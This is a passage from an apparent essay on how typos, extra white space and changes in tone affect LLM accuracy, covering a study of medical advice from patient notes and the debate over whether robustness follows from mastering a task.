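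Several kinds of noise together can reduce accuracy far more than one kind alone. Applying two changes in a row lowered the accuracy of Qwen 3 8B on MMLU by as much as 45%. Real messages often combine errors, since someone typing in a hurry is likely to skip both capitals and spaces. A test that adds one kind of noise at a time may therefore underestimate the effect of a messy message, even if it adds more of that noise than real messages contain.

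### Messages from patients

A wrong answer from an LLM can endanger a patient. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) examined how medically irrelevant details affect the advice LLMs give. They altered thousands of patient notes in nine ways and asked four models, including GPT-4, whether the patient should manage at home, come in for a visit or receive a resource such as a lab test.

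Among the nine changes, typos and extra white space are noise in the sense used here. The researchers added them to imitate patients with limited English or little experience with computers. Other changes alter the tone, for example by adding hesitant phrases, slang or dramatic expressions, and some swap or remove references to the patient's gender.

MIT News reports in *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* that the models suggested managing at home 7 to 9% more often for each of the nine types of change to the text, including typos and white space alone. Colourful language had the largest effect, so tone mattered more than typing errors, but the narrow range suggests the difference was small.

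A typo in "stomach" carries no medical information, so a model that changes its advice because of one has made a mistake on at least one version. A doctor could in principle learn something about a patient's state of mind from dramatic or hesitant language. The case that a change in tone leaves the correct advice unchanged is therefore weaker, even though the researchers intended tone to be irrelevant and kept symptoms, medication and earlier diagnoses the same.

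The noise shifted the models' advice towards less care, which is more worrying than the number of errors. Random noise should instead push advice both ways, wrongly telling some patients to stay at home and others to come in. A score that counts both mistakes equally would hide this shift. The models also made about 7% more errors for women, even after the researchers removed explicit references to gender.

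In follow-up work, the same changes did not affect the accuracy of human clinicians, which suggests that the altered messages were still clear. Most noise tests lack this kind of human baseline. However, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the exact percentages may not apply to newer models.

### Whether robustness follows from mastery

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that models become robust on a task as they master it. If a question is very easy for a model, the model will answer it correctly however it is written. They conclude that researchers can spend less effort measuring robustness separately, because it will improve as models do. They also consider models ready for use on older tasks that they have mastered.

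Across nine models and six datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. Average accuracy ranged from 97% on IMDB to 45% on GPQA, and models gave the most stable answers on the easy datasets. An independent benchmark of questions about tables gave a similar result, with a correlation of 0.91 between performance and robustness across datasets.

Near-ties between answers are a plausible explanation for this. In the French tests by Yu and colleagues, typos mostly changed answers where the model's two best options were nearly tied, and a model that has mastered a task should have few such ties. The scores of Gemma 3 4B are consistent with this. Between 10% and 70% noise, the model lost 29% of its margin over guessing on reading comprehension, its best task, and 66% on exam questions, its worst.

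But a relationship between tasks doesn't mean that two models with the same accuracy are equally robust. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller one on 56%. With 100 questions, a 22-point gap is unlikely to be chance. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues mention this case but regard differences between models as secondary.

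The Llama models on TriviaQA differ even more. The 8B and 70B models scored 69.1% and 72.8% on clean questions, but four changes lowered the 8B model's score by 17.2 points and the 70B model's by only 2.2. The clean score may understate how well the 70B model had mastered the questions, because the test cut answers off after 20 tokens and drew them at random from the model's probabilities, which can turn a known answer into a wrong one. That would reconcile the results with the theory but make the theory less useful, because a company can only see the score.

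A model can also be stable because it is consistently wrong. On FinQA, a set of financial questions about tables, Llama 3.1 8B got 4% right and had the highest robustness score of the 14 models, 0.63. It got nearly every version wrong, so changing the prompt had little effect on whether its answers were correct.

The Japanese tests contradict the theory more directly. Averaged over the 11 models, clean accuracy was 84.7% on everyday common-sense questions and 56.3% on a Japanese version of MMLU. If mastery protected against noise, the common-sense questions should have suffered less. In fact, keys in the wrong order lowered accuracy by 10.8 points on the common-sense questions and 2.5 on the exam questions. For a single wrong key, the losses were 11.7 and 4.2 points. (The paper's summary line gives a larger loss on the exam questions for a wrong key, but the individual scores of the 11 models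 average out to 4.2.)

Part of this is the same problem with guessing as before, since weak models were already close to 25% on the exam questions. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-OSS-20B was very good at both tasks:

| GPT-OSS-20B | Clean | Keys in the wrong order | One wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 94.5% | 78.1% | 79.7% |
| Exam questions | 88.3% | 81.2% | 79.7% |

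A defender of the mastery view could reply that the noise turned the common-sense questions into different questions. If the questions are short, a meaningless string may replace the only word that identifies the answer, and then a person would fail too. Mibayashi and Ohshima did not test people on the noisy questions, so this objection remains open. The exact size of the gap is also uncertain, because each dataset had only 128 questions.

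Romanou and colleagues found that changes to the prompt accounted for more than half of the variance in right and wrong answers on MMLU and GPQA. This finding and the seemingly opposite conclusion of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues can both be true, because a share of the variance shows where errors come from, not how many there are. Romanou and colleagues explain their result by saying that models have largely mastered these tests, so sensitivity to noise remains. But that explanation fits GPQA badly, because the nine open models averaged only 45% there.

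Which task a model has mastered also matters. Gourabathina, quoted in MIT News, says developers often train and test medical models on exam questions but use them to judge how serious a patient's condition is. A high exam score is not evidence that a model has mastered that task. The clinicians, who do this work every day, were unaffected by the noise, as the mastery view would predict for people who have mastered the task.

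On balance, high accuracy on clean text makes large losses from noise less likely, and for long film reviews noise testing can reasonably be a low priority. On other tasks, clean accuracy is weaker evidence of robustness. Most of the evidence linking the two comes from tests that changed a prompt's wording and settings, while the clearest exceptions come from tests that altered the letters. For example, the clean TriviaQA scores of the two larger Llama models differed by less than four points, but one model lost nearly eight times as much as the other after four small changes.
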